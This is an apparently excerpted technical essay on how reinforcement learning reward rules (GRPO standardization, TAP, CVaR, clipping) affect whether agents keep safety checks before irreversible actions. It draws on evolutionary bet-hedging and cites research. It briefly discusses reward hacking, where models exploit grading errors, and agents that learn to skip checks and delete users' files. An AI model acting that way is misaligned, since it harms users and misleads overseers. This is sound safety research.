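
Under a linear rule, each update multiplies the weight by 1 + ηRₜ. This resembles biological growth more closely, because the reward enters the factor directly. For small steps,

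log(1 + ηR) ≈ ηR − η²R²/2

If the trainer measures rewards from a baseline close to their mean, a behavior's average growth per update is about η(m − ηv/2), where m is the behavior's mean reward and v is the variance of its batch average. Variance therefore slows the behavior's growth about as much as lowering its mean reward by ηv/2 would.

This penalty is small because the step size is small. In the foraging model, the lineage is multiplied by the whole payoff each generation. If the linear rule used the same payoffs with a step size of 0.01, the safe choice would multiply its weight by 1.018 and the risky choice by 1.002 or 1.038. The risky choice's geometric mean is 1.0198, so it would win, even with one decision and completely shared luck. The safe choice would win only if the step size exceeded about 0.16.

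Averaging over a batch reduces the penalty further. If s² is the variance of one rollout's reward, ρ the correlation between rollouts and B the number of rollouts that show the behavior, the variance of the batch average is

v = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/B)

Peters and Adamou (2022), in *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle*, found the same effect in a model of organisms that share food. Random variation in an organism's growth lowers its long-run growth rate by half the variance if it lives alone. When N organisms with independent luck repeatedly pool what they have and divide it equally, the reduction for each is only 1/N as large. Gradient training similarly pools the rewards in a batch before updating the model.

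With a step size of 0.01, a variance of 1 and 512 rollouts, the linear rule gives these penalties:

| How the rollouts share luck | Correlation ρ | Cost of variance, in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Every rollout has separate luck | 0 | 0.00001 |
| 64 tasks with eight rollouts each, and identical luck within a task | 0.014 | 0.00008 |
| Moderately shared luck across the batch | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| One stroke of luck for the whole batch | 1 | 0.005 |

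In the SafeTask example with the price tables, checking lowered the average reward by 0.10, and the quick route's reward had a variance of about 0.23. Even if every rollout in a batch met the hazard at once, the linear rule would penalize the quick route by only about 0.001, which is nearly ninety times too small to offset the reward lost by checking. With independent hazards, the penalty would be hundreds of times smaller still.

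Actual training is closer to the exponential rule, under which even this small penalty disappears. A policy gradient adds to the parameters that determine the log-weights. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that in a simple table of actions, adding payoffs to the log-weights is equivalent to a standard discrete version of evolution with exponentiated payoffs. Rewards don't add up perfectly, because ordinary softmax gradients have an extra factor and parameters affect behavior nonlinearly. But the resulting corrections to a single update are on the order of the step size squared, so they are small when the steps are small.

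Current methods also use exponential updates explicitly. The algorithm in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) multiplies an action's probability by the exponential of the step size times the action's estimated value. The "variance" in the title refers to differences in value between actions, and the algorithm adds a bonus for it. It doesn't penalize actions with uncertain outcomes.

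*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) examines a related method for language models. The exact update requires a normalizing term that is hard to estimate, so developers substitute the mean reward. This penalizes large changes in probability, most strongly when the mean reward is low. The penalty makes early learning slower and more stable, but it applies to sudden moves toward caution as much as toward risk.

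### The same contrast in game theory

Game theorists have proved a more general version of this difference. In *The emergence of rational behavior in the presence of stochastic perturbations*, Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2009) studied players who keep a running score for each strategy, disturbed by random shocks, and choose high-scoring strategies exponentially more often. They proved that a strategy whose expected payoff is always lower than some alternative's still dies out, however strong the shocks are. For the standard evolutionary model, where shocks affect the size of each population, earlier work had proved this only for sufficiently weak shocks.

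The equations for the two models differ by a term containing half the variance. In the evolutionary model, noise lowers a strategy's long-run growth by that amount. Exponential learning has no such loss because the noise enters the running score before the exponential turns scores into probabilities.

*Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2014) adds an intermediate case, in which players copy others based on the latest payoffs. If two strategies have the same expected payoff, each one's chance of taking over equals its initial share, whatever its variance. Noise can therefore decide the outcome without favoring the safer strategy. If players instead copy based on cumulative payoffs, the noise averages out and the strategy with the better mean wins again.

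The outcome of a single training run doesn't show whether the update rule favors or penalizes caution, because a careful behavior can disappear after several unlucky batches or take over after a few catastrophes. Testing for hedging requires holding mean rewards fixed and checking whether variance consistently changes which behavior wins across many runs.

Ordinary gradient training should hardly penalize variance, so it gives almost no support to bet-hedging in the strict sense. The main exception is when the developer deliberately includes a variance penalty in the objective. An early mistake in a long task may also ruin later steps, but training still averages the final reward with those of other rollouts.

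A drought can wipe out Cohen's seeds, but a rare disaster in training also has a much weaker effect on a behavior. With a step size of 0.01, a reward of −1.5 for the whole batch multiplies the behavior's weight by exp(−0.015), a reduction of 1.5 percent that later batches can reverse. A training run of thousands of updates is more like the life of an animal that makes thousands of foraging decisions before it breeds.

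### A possible exception: the noise in gradients

The derivation treats small steps as nearly harmless, but finite steps do have systematic effects in neural networks. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied training that takes each step on a minibatch, a small sample of the data. Developers usually think of such training as minimizing a loss C, the average error. With a small but finite step size ε, the average path instead follows a modified loss:

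C + (ε/4)‖∇C‖² + (ε/4) × average of ‖∇Ĉᵢ − ∇C‖²

Here ∇C is the gradient on all the data, and ∇Ĉᵢ is the gradient on minibatch i. The last term penalizes parameters at which the gradient varies from one minibatch to another. For small batches, this penalty grows in proportion to the step size divided by the batch size. Researchers call it implicit regularization because nobody adds it to the loss.

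Smith and colleagues tested the result on image classifiers. Adding the penalty explicitly improved accuracy on new images when the step size was small, and the best penalty strength equaled the best step size for training without the penalty. In another test, they took sixteen smaller steps on each minibatch, which weakens the implicit penalty. Accuracy fell from 93.5 to 88.8 percent, even with the best step size for each method.

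Finite steps can therefore penalize variance in gradients, and the effect is large enough to matter for image classifiers. Gradient variance is different from reward variance, but the two are related in reinforcement learning because a rollout's reward scales its contribution to the gradient. This raises the question of whether the penalty would favor safe behavior.

Consider a model that chooses between a safe behavior and a risky one with the same mean reward. The safe reward is constant, and the risky reward has variance s². If the model takes the risk with probability p, and the trainer subtracts the mean reward, the variance of one rollout's gradient with respect to the log-odds of taking the risk is

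p(1 − p)²s²

This is zero both when the model never takes the risk and when it always does, because the gradient vanishes when the choice is certain. It is largest at p = 1/3. A penalty on gradient noise would therefore make a model more cautious if it takes the risk less than a third of the time, and more reckless if it takes it more often. An agent that usually skips its checks would learn to skip them even more. But with a step size of 0.01, 512 rollouts and a variance of 1, the whole penalty is less than a millionth of a unit of reward.

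The formula in this calculation comes from a setting that differs from post-training. Smith and colleagues assumed plain gradient descent on a fixed set of examples, with each example used once per pass and a step size small enough for their approximation to hold. In reinforcement learning, every update changes the model that produces the next rollouts. Developers also typically use an optimizer such as Adam, which keeps running averages of recent gradients and their squares.

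Adam's settings affect whether it tends to move toward or away from sharp regions, where a small change in the parameters changes the loss a lot. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) predicted that a longer memory for squared gradients strengthens the pull toward sharp regions when batches are large, but can counteract it when batches are small. Their experiments with language models supported these predictions, but they measured how well the models generalized, not whether they became more careful.

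A developer can also deliberately penalize the size of the gradient. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this leads to flat maxima, where small changes to the model have little effect on its reward, and that the reward model's scores are more accurate there. The penalty might therefore make the model less likely to exploit grading errors. But a policy at a flat maximum can still be risky. For example, a policy of always deleting the folder may earn nearly the same average reward when its parameters change slightly, and still destroy someone's files in one episode out of ten.

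### Selection between releases

If compounding hardly occurs within training, it might still occur between one model and the next. Developers often reuse a model's data, reward design and training methods in its successor if the model succeeds, and may abandon some of them if it fails seriously in public. The lineage is then the training recipe, and each release is a generation.

Risk at this level is mostly shared, because every copy of a release has the same weights and therefore the same flaws. Publicity can also turn an individual accident into a shared loss. If a model erases one user's home directory, that is a single bad episode among millions, but if a report of it spreads, it may damage trust in the whole model.

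Suppose that a careless recipe increases a developer's users by 30 percent in nine releases out of ten, but the tenth has a public failure that drives away 70 percent of them. A careful recipe is slower to use and gains 15 percent every time. The careless recipe has the higher arithmetic mean growth factor, 1.20 against 1.15, but the lower geometric mean, 1.12 against 1.15. In this invented example, caution is a true hedge because the careful recipe leaves the developer with more users in the long run.

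However, the careful recipe's long-run advantage may take too many releases to appear. After five releases, the careless recipe has a 59 percent chance of having had no failure, in which case it is well ahead. After ten, the careful recipe leads with a probability of 65 percent. Training involves thousands of updates, but a developer makes far fewer releases, and the market, the technology and the developer's goals may all change between them. Stearns raised the same problem about rare bad years, but selection among releases has far fewer generations in which to resolve it.

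*Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations* (Overton and Sharkey, 2021) models populations in which neighbors compete to replace an individual that dies, with chances proportional to their fitness. Shared risk penalizes a type with variable fitness in groups of any size, while independent risk averages out in large groups but matters when only a few neighbors compete.

For example, suppose a safe competitor has a fitness of 1, and a risky one has a fitness of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. If one of each competes for a place, the safe one wins 53.3 percent of the time, although both have the same mean fitness. With a hundred of each and independent luck, the safe type's chance falls to about 50.03 percent. A market with a handful of leading models is closer to the first case, so bad luck that affects only one developer could still give more predictable models an advantage.

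This argument is speculative. It rests on a plausible analogy, and the figures for user growth are only illustrative. Testing it would require a history of releases that recorded how often each model took precautions, which failures became public, and which parts of its training the developer kept. The test would also have to separate caution from other reasons a model succeeds, because users and developers choose whole models, and a careless model that is much better at programming could easily outlast a careful one.

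Unlike evolution, developers can also add a sandbox, restrict a tool or correct one behavior without dropping the model. OpenAI corrected one behavior when it rewarded its coding model for leaving users' edits alone. Such a reward lets the precaution spread without any penalty on variance. Since developers respond to the failures they learn about, this slower form of selection may favor models whose failures are hard to notice as well as models that fail less often.

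## How the rewards for one task are combined

Small updates hardly penalize variance, so risk aversion has to come from an earlier step, when the trainer combines the rewards of several rollouts of the same task. Developers can choose among several rules for combining them, and the rule can determine whether the model keeps a check after training.

### Five rules and two policies

Suppose an agent can act at once or check first. Acting at once earns 1 nine times in ten, but the tenth time a hazard turns the reward into −0.5. Checking costs a premium of 0.3 and always prevents the loss, so it earns 0.7 every time. Five rules score the two policies as follows, where E stands for the average over rollouts:

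| Rule | Formula | Acting at once | Checking | Highest premium worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | E[r] | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Geometric mean | exp(E[log(1 + r)]) − 1 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Entropic risk, κ = 2 | −(1/κ) log E[e^(−κr)] | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Conditional value at risk, α = 25 percent | average of r over the worst share α | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Best of four | E[max(r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄)] | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.0002 |

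Mean reward, the geometric mean and best-of-four favor acting at once. Entropic risk and conditional value at risk (CVaR) favor the check.

CVaR averages only the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst quarter of the unchecked rollouts averages 0.40, because it consists of the 10 percent of rollouts that end in a loss and another 15 percent that succeed. As long as α is at least as large as the hazard probability p, CVaR multiplies the expected loss by 1/α, so checking scores higher when pL/α > c. The two policies score the same at α = 50 percent, and at α = 100 percent CVaR equals the ordinary mean.

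Entropic risk uses every rollout. Dong and colleagues note that for small risks it is close to the mean minus κ/2 times the variance. In this example, that approximation gives 0.65 for acting at once, but the true value is 0.47. Variance therefore understates a rare, large loss here, as it did for Cohen's seeds.

Best-of-k counts only the highest reward among k attempts. It suits a mathematics problem, where a person can discard the wrong answers and keep the right one. It doesn't suit a task where an attempt might delete files, because discarding the attempt doesn't restore them.

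The geometric mean comes from the theory of bet-hedging, where zero means that a plant leaves no descendants. It is less suited to rewards, because their zero point is arbitrary. The geometric mean needs positive numbers, so the table adds 1 to each reward first. Adding 0.6 instead would reverse the result, with geometric means of 1.30 for checking and 1.21 for acting at once.

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, nevertheless built a reinforcement learning method on the geometric mean. They start from a repeated coin toss that raises an agent's total by 50 percent on heads and cuts it by 40 percent on tails. The expected total grows, but almost every individual run shrinks toward zero. To handle negative rewards, they add up the rewards over a window of N steps, take the Nth root of the sum's absolute value and restore its sign. They then train the agent to maximize a weighted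 mix of this quantity and the ordinary expected reward.

The method outperformed conventional ones in simulations, though not with language models. It also has a drawback for insurance, because the root shrinks large losses as well as large gains. With a window of five steps, a total of −32 scores −2, while −1 scores −1.

### Eight rollouts, four of which check

GRPO's group standardization looks like a harmless change of scale, but it changes which behavior training favors.

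If four of the eight rollouts of one task check and no hazard appears, those four earn r₀ − c and the other four earn r₀. The mean is r₀ − c/2 and the standard deviation is c/2, so every checking rollout gets an advantage of −1 and every other rollout gets +1. Because c cancels out, a check that lowers the reward by 0.003 is discouraged as strongly as one that lowers it by 0.3. With only two rollouts, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

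Now suppose one unchecked rollout ends in a catastrophe, with a loss L so large that the premium is negligible. That rollout's reward is 7L/8 below the group's mean, and the other seven rewards are L/8 above it. Dividing by the standard deviation, √7·L/8, gives that rollout −√7, or about −2.65, and each of the others about +0.38, however large L is.

Dong and colleagues prove this for any group in which some but not all rollouts end in a violation. If k of G rollouts do, and the penalty is large, each violator's advantage approaches −√((G − k)/k) and each other rollout's approaches √(k/(G − k)). The squared advantages always add up to G, so a larger penalty cannot enlarge the group's update. For the eight rollouts, the results are:

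| Unchecked rollouts that suffer the loss | Advantage of each | Advantage of each checking rollout | Total for the four checking rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −1 | −4 |
| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 | +1.51 |
| 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +2.31 |
| 3 | −1.29 | +0.77 | +3.10 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | +4 |

Advantages within a group add up to zero, so training makes checking more common if the total in the last column is positive on average. If the hazard strikes each unchecked rollout independently with probability p, the condition is

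−4(1 − p)⁴ + 1.51 × 4p(1 − p)³ + 2.31 × 6p²(1 − p)² + 3.10 × 4p³(1 − p) + 4p⁴ > 0

which holds when p exceeds about 25 percent. If the whole group shares the hazard, all four unchecked rollouts suffer the loss or none does. The condition is then −4(1 − p) + 4p > 0, so the hazard has to appear in more than half of the groups.

With these thresholds, the break-even rule no longer holds. For the earlier disk-cleaning agent, with a premium of 0.05 and a loss of 1.5, listing the files raises the average reward whenever the hazard probability exceeds 3.3 percent. Yet GRPO with eight rollouts would gradually remove the habit at a hazard probability of 10 percent, and even at 20 percent.

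The 25 percent figure assumes that the loss is much larger than the premium. With a premium of 0.3 and a loss of 1.5, for example, the threshold under independent hazards is about 32 percent, compared with 20 percent under mean reward. The figure also assumes that the small constant trainers add to the standard deviation, to avoid dividing by zero, is negligible compared with the spread of rewards. Otherwise the constant reduces the penalty on checks with a very small premium.

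The calculation also assumes that half of the rollouts check. The threshold is about 22 percent if only one of the eight checks, 35 percent if six do and 50 percent if seven do. Checking could therefore stop becoming more common before every rollout checks. If a hazard affects 30 percent of unchecked rollouts, training would strengthen checking when four of the eight rollouts check but weaken it when six do.

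For independent hazards, the threshold also falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one catastrophe. It is just under 10 percent with 32 rollouts, half of them checking, and approaches the break-even value c/L in very large groups. For a shared hazard, the threshold stays at 50 percent at any group size.

### Why shared hazards work against caution

Shared risk favors dormancy in Cohen's desert, where a drought strikes every seed at once, but under group standardization it makes training favor checking less. Suppose a hazard strikes a quarter of unchecked rollouts. If it strikes them independently, 68 percent of groups contain at least one catastrophe, compared with only 25 percent if the rollouts in each group share the hazard. The average number of catastrophes is the same, but four in one group favor checking less than three times as strongly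 as one does, and every group without a catastrophe favors not checking.

The developer's task design determines which case applies. If every rollout starts with the same folder, either all of them face the hazard or none do. Dong and colleagues instead draw the hidden state separately for each rollout, which makes the model more likely to learn to check under GRPO.

A check that doesn't lower the reward avoids the problem. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, an unnecessary check leaves all rewards equal in a group where every rollout succeeds, so the group has no effect. When one unchecked rollout fails, each rollout that checked gets +0.38, three times as much as it would without the division.

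*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the general result for such rewards. If q is the success rate on a task, GRPO with large groups follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √q instead of q. This gives a small improvement in q a weight of 1/√(q(1 − q)), which is about five times as large at a success rate of 99 percent as at 50 percent. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards therefore strengthens the training signal for unpenalized checks against rare failures. But with even a small penalty for each tool call, groups in which no hazard occurs train the model against the same checks.

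### Larger penalties and heavier weights

Raising the penalties on a reckless agent may do little to reduce the harm it causes. Dong and colleagues multiplied every negative reward by 4 or 8 while training with GRPO. Even at eight times the original penalty, their three models caused harm in 94 to 96 percent of the SafeTask episodes with a hazard, compared with about 99 percent at the original penalty. Where violations did fall, the agents were not checking more.

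The cancellation would produce a weak response like this one, but it may not be the whole explanation. The experiment used groups of 32, where the threshold is lower than in groups of eight. The models also rarely checked before training, each run lasted only 40 steps, and checking in SafeTask substantially reduces the reward.

The paper's own method, TAP, gives rollout i a weight wᵢ proportional to e^(−2zᵢ), where zᵢ is its standardized reward, and an advantage of 1 − G·wᵢ. Standardizing the rewards first matters because rollouts become more alike during training. With raw rewards, the extra weight on bad outcomes would shrink as the rewards moved closer together, and training would drift back toward maximizing the mean reward.

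In the group of eight, a single catastrophe now gives the violator −6.87 and everyone else +0.98. A hazard-free group still gives the checking rollouts −0.96. The hazard probabilities above which each rule favors checking, with half of the rollouts checking and a very large loss, are:

| Rule | Independent hazard, 8 rollouts | Independent hazard, 32 rollouts | Shared hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean, no division | c/L | c/L | c/L |
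| Group standardization (GRPO) | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Standardization with entropic weights (TAP) | 16% | 4% | 50% |

TAP makes a large difference when the hazard varies within the group, as it did in TAP's experiments on caution before irreversible actions. It does not change the threshold in the last column. When all the unchecked rollouts in a group earn the same reward, comparing rollouts only within that group reveals no risk. Developers who want a method that relies on such comparisons to teach caution should therefore vary the hidden hazard among rollouts of the same task.

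### Removing the division, and clipping rewards

The simplest fix is to not divide by the standard deviation and just use the reward minus the group's mean. This change is part of Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a variant that Verma recommends for a related reason. Dividing by a small standard deviation exaggerates the advantages on tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves.

For the disk-cleaning agent, a hazard-free group of eight then gives each checking rollout only −0.025. One catastrophe gives each of them +0.16, and the violator gets −1.29. Over many groups, the average total for the four checking rollouts is

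2(pL − c)

At a hazard rate of 10 percent this is +0.2, so training strengthens the check. The break-even rule again holds for both shared and independent hazards, and a larger penalty now has a proportionally larger effect.

It is less clear whether removing the division harms training in other ways. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested Dr. GRPO on school mathematics with a one-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 52.9 and 54.4 percent in two runs, compared with 52.6 percent for the standard method. The average gain was smaller than the difference between the two runs. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some benefit from removing the division, which amplifies noise on tasks whose rewards vary little.

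*GDPO* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from training a small model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Standard GRPO produced the right format 76 percent of the time. GRPO without the division averaged zero percent over five runs, although the accuracy of the calls fell by only about one percentage point. A developer who adds a reward for precautions to a reward for finishing the task could similarly find that the model improves on one and doesn't learn the other.

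The division can change the behavior a model settles into, as well as how fast it learns. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* calculated the balance between two answers under a bonus for diversity, and found that the division shifted it by up to 0.19. Trained models with nine billion parameters came within 0.01 of the calculated values. The bonus had nothing to do with safety, but the result makes it more plausible that calculations like the one for eight rollouts describe real training.

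Trainers can separately choose to clip rewards, and the effect depends on whether they clip high or low rewards. Suppose a catastrophe lowers the reward from 1 to −14 and a check lowers it by 0.05. At a hazard rate of 1 percent, the expected loss from the catastrophe is 0.15, so the check is worthwhile. If the trainer raises every reward below −1 to −1, the catastrophe lowers the reward by only 2. The expected loss falls to 0.02, less than the loss from checking, and training on the mean reward gradually removes the check. A floor like this changes little under group standardization, which already cancels out the size of the loss.

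A ceiling on rewards has the opposite effect. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes return capping, which treats all rewards above a certain level as equal to that level. If the level is the right quantile of the best policy's rewards, maximizing the capped mean also maximizes CVaR. With a cap of 0.7, the agent that acts at once in the first example averages 0.58, while the agent that checks still averages 0.70. The cap removes the extra reward for skipping the check but doesn't change the loss.

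### Should a trainer be averse to risk?

Dong and colleagues argue that a trainer should be risk-averse because users are. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) provides good evidence that users are risk-averse. It reviews surveys of intuition, laboratory experiments and field data, and concludes that most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations. A user also bears a loss alone. If an agent destroys one person's photographs, that person gains nothing from the few seconds it has saved each of a million other people.

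Another argument for caution applies when a particular user's wishes are unknown. The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that someone deciding for another person should assume that person is as cautious as is reasonable, unless they know otherwise. In her example, recounted by Clatterbuck and colleagues, a carpool driver discovers that the rear seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without repairing the belts, but not to repair them and arrive late.

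Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that this asymmetry holds in general. A client whose financial adviser invests too cautiously also has grounds for complaint, because the client has lost a chance of higher returns. Treating losses as more serious than missed gains is already risk-averse, so the principle cannot justify risk aversion without assuming it.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Johanna Thoma finds a case for both attitudes, depending on whose decision it is. Thoma imagines a rescue center that can send its team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a designer who decides a hundred such cases at once would save 100 people with the cautious rule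 and an expected 150 with the risky one. The chance that the risky rule saves fewer than 100 is below half a percent.

From the designer's position, then, a trainer should maximize the mean, but an agent acting for one user may need to be cautious in the same situation. Thoma regards this as a real conflict, because agents that are cautious on each user's behalf almost certainly produce worse results overall, while risk-neutral agents make choices that individual users would not have made for themselves.

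The designer's argument, as Thoma states, requires the outcomes of the rescues to be independent. If a single coin toss settled all hundred rescues, the risky rule would save 300 people or none, with equal probability, and repetition would offer no protection. Copies of a language model come close to this case when they share a flaw that the same situation triggers in all of them, but they are closer to Thoma's case when the hazard comes from something peculiar to one user's files.

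Repetition can also help a single user. Over a hundred tasks with the rewards in the first table, acting at once earns 85 on average and checking earns 70, and the chance that acting at once does worse is about 0.1 percent. But this assumes that good episodes can make up for bad ones. For a user who loses an irreplaceable archive, they can't, unless the reward already counts the loss in full.

The case for mean reward depends mainly on that qualification. If the loss in the reward covers everything bad about the outcome for the user, including its irreversibility, the mean is the user's expected utility, and a second adjustment for risk would count the same harm twice. The mathematics partly supports this view. Maximizing entropic risk is equivalent to maximizing the mean of a transformed reward, −e^(−κr). In the first example, raising the loss from 1.5 to 5.3 and keeping the ordinary mean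 gives the same highest premium, 0.53, as entropic risk with κ at 2.

Much of the dispute is therefore about where to introduce the aversion. Setting a penalty to match the harm works only if the developer can estimate how much the harm matters to users, including harms that no grader has yet recorded. The training algorithm must also respond to the size of the penalty, which standard GRPO largely fails to do. Dong and colleagues accept that a larger penalty could make training favor checking if the trainer used raw rewards.

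Someone who prefers a risk-averse rule must assume that the reward measures how well the task went but doesn't yet reflect how much the user minds the bad cases. They must also assume that users can't spread the loss through backups, compensation or repeated use, and that the developer knows how averse to be. Choosing κ or α is as much a value judgment as choosing a penalty. A developer can set a separate penalty for each kind of harm, so penalties work better when the hazards are known and the division has been removed. A risk-averse rule is more useful when the developer can rank outcomes but has little idea how much worse the worst ones are.

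### What risk-sensitive training has achieved

If users differ in how much risk they accept, a developer could let them choose. Thoma suggests that agents acting for individuals might need personalized risk settings. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model with an adjustable risk setting, the CVaR level α, which it takes as an extra input. They trained it at five levels between 10 and 90 percent and tested it at levels in between.

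One task was to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. The comparison models each had a fixed level of risk aversion:

| Model | Average score, worst 20 percent | Average score, worst 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for the worst 10 percent | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained for the worst 90 percent | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable model | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training a fixed model for the worst 10 percent more than doubled its score in the tail but lowered the broader average by 0.10. The adjustable model removed the need to choose between the two, because its behavior changed with the setting. It needed about 1 percent more parameters and 8 percent more training time than a fixed model.

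The scores varied by more than 0.2 between runs, so small differences mean little. The results come from a model with only 70 million parameters, although Liu and colleagues report similar findings with models of up to eight billion. The risk was also in the text the model wrote, which an automated grader could read, whereas a hazard for an agent may be in a file the agent never opened.

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used risk aversion to improve mathematical reasoning. The method groups questions into bundles and adds up the scores in each. It gives extra weight to the worst fifth of the bundles and stops rewarding improvement in the best fifth. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.7 percent on six difficult mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.4 percent for GRPO and 43.9 percent for the best competing variant. A risk-seeking version of the method stopped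 improving earlier because it neglected the hard questions.

Much of the gain depended on the bundles. On two easier benchmarks, RiskPO averaged 68.3 percent with bundles of five and 65.8 percent without bundling, which was below GRPO's 66.6 percent. Dong and colleagues explain why a risk measure can do little with a single question. When a reward can only be 0 or 1, any rule that depends on the reward alone makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, just as GRPO does, and can change only the strength of the effect. "Risk" in RiskPO means questions that the model finds hard. The method's success is evidence that emphasizing bad outcomes in training can improve ability, but it doesn't show whether a model will give up some expected reward to avoid a hidden hazard.

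CVaR also wastes data. Luo and Delage explain that a trainer optimizing the worst quarter of outcomes discards three quarters of its rollouts and learns nothing from the successful ones. If the worst outcomes all have the same reward, there is no update. In the group of eight with no hazard, the two worst rollouts are both checks with equal rewards, so CVaR at 25 percent does not penalize them, while GRPO would. But if only one rollout checks, it is the worst in the group, and CVaR penalizes it, as GRPO would.

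A test by Dong and colleagues on financial data shows most clearly how much caution can lower the average reward. A simple learner chose among the US stock market, one-month Treasury bills and cash, with rewards drawn from annual returns between 1927 and 2025. GRPO settled on stocks, with an expected return of 12.2 percent a year, while TAP settled on Treasury bills, which earned 3.3 percent. In a second test, on planting dates for maize, both methods found the same date, which was best both on average and in the worst case.

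TAP's choice of Treasury bills is much more cautious than bet-hedging requires. Stock returns in the data had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Even with that volatility, their geometric mean growth was roughly 10 percent a year, about three times the return on the bills. Bet-hedging would therefore favor stocks for a lineage whose holdings compound each year. TAP is more cautious because it standardizes rewards before applying its risk aversion, so the same setting applies whether the rewards in a group differ by a little or a lot.

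## Hazard frequency, task length and warning signs

The thresholds for checking under each reward rule are averages over many groups of rollouts. A training run has a limited number of groups, and a rare hazard may not occur in any of them. If a hazard occurs in an average of one unchecked rollout in 10,000, the chance that it occurs in none of 10,000 unchecked rollouts is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent. When the hazard never occurs during a run, checking only lowers the reward.

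### Hazards too rare to appear

Suppose each unchecked rollout has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that reduces reward by 1,000, and a check reduces reward by 0.05. The expected loss without the check is 0.1, twice the reduction from checking, so by the break-even rule training on mean reward should strengthen the check. But a run with 2,000 unchecked rollouts has an 82 percent chance of containing no disaster. In the other 18 percent of runs, a single disaster reduces total reward by ten times as much as 2,000 checks would.

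The policy gradient is unbiased here, meaning that its average over all possible runs points in the right direction. But about four runs out of five produce a weak push against checking, while the fifth produces a very large push toward it. A developer who trains the model once will therefore probably get the weak push against checking. The large push may also be weakened, because group standardization cancels the size of a large loss and caps on each update can limit how far one bad rollout moves the model. As a result, even the average may turn against checking.

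*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) shows that if the reward is zero except after an event of probability ε, the average gradient in any direction is at most √ε times its root-mean-square size in a single rollout. For an event with probability 1 in 10,000, √ε is one hundredth. Averaging over n rollouts improves the signal-to-noise ratio by roughly √n, so the signal needs about 10,000 rollouts to match the noise.

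Hazards that are merely uncommon can cause trouble too. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a medical model with four billion parameters on simulated patients. The agent could ask about clinical findings, at 0.03 per question, before committing to a decision. Its reward depended on how well the decision suited the patient's hidden condition. In one task, deciding on prescription refills, they first fine-tuned the model on careful example dialogues and then applied GRPO:

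| Stage | Questions per case | Average reward, all cases | Average reward, high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.2 | 0.386 | 0.151 |
| After fine-tuning | 2.8 | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| After GRPO | 1.3 | 0.431 | 0.032 |

The last column is imprecise because only 7 of the 60 test cases were high-risk and the results come from a single run. GRPO also succeeded by the standard of mean reward, which rose by about a third overall.

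A second task, diagnosing chest and abdominal complaints, is harder to explain that way. Murphy and Saenz calculated that the best possible strategy under the same reward asks about 3.9 questions per case. The original model asked 2.5, and after GRPO it asked an average of 1.8 across three runs. The penalty for asking can't account for this shortfall, because the best strategy faces the same penalty. One likely cause is that all eight rollouts in a group started from the same patient and so shared the hazard, which is the case where group standardization is least favorable to checks. A small model may also make poor use of the answers, so that it would gain less from asking than the best strategy does.

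### Learning from experience and the hot stove effect

People who learn from small samples also neglect rare events. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 100 students chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds, and the others learned them by clicking on two buttons as often as they liked before choosing. One problem closely resembles an insurance decision, with a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent accepted it, compared with 28 percent of those who had sampled.

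The students took a median of only 15 draws per problem. In the insurance-like problem, all twelve students who saw the large loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with six of the thirteen who saw it at least as often as expected.

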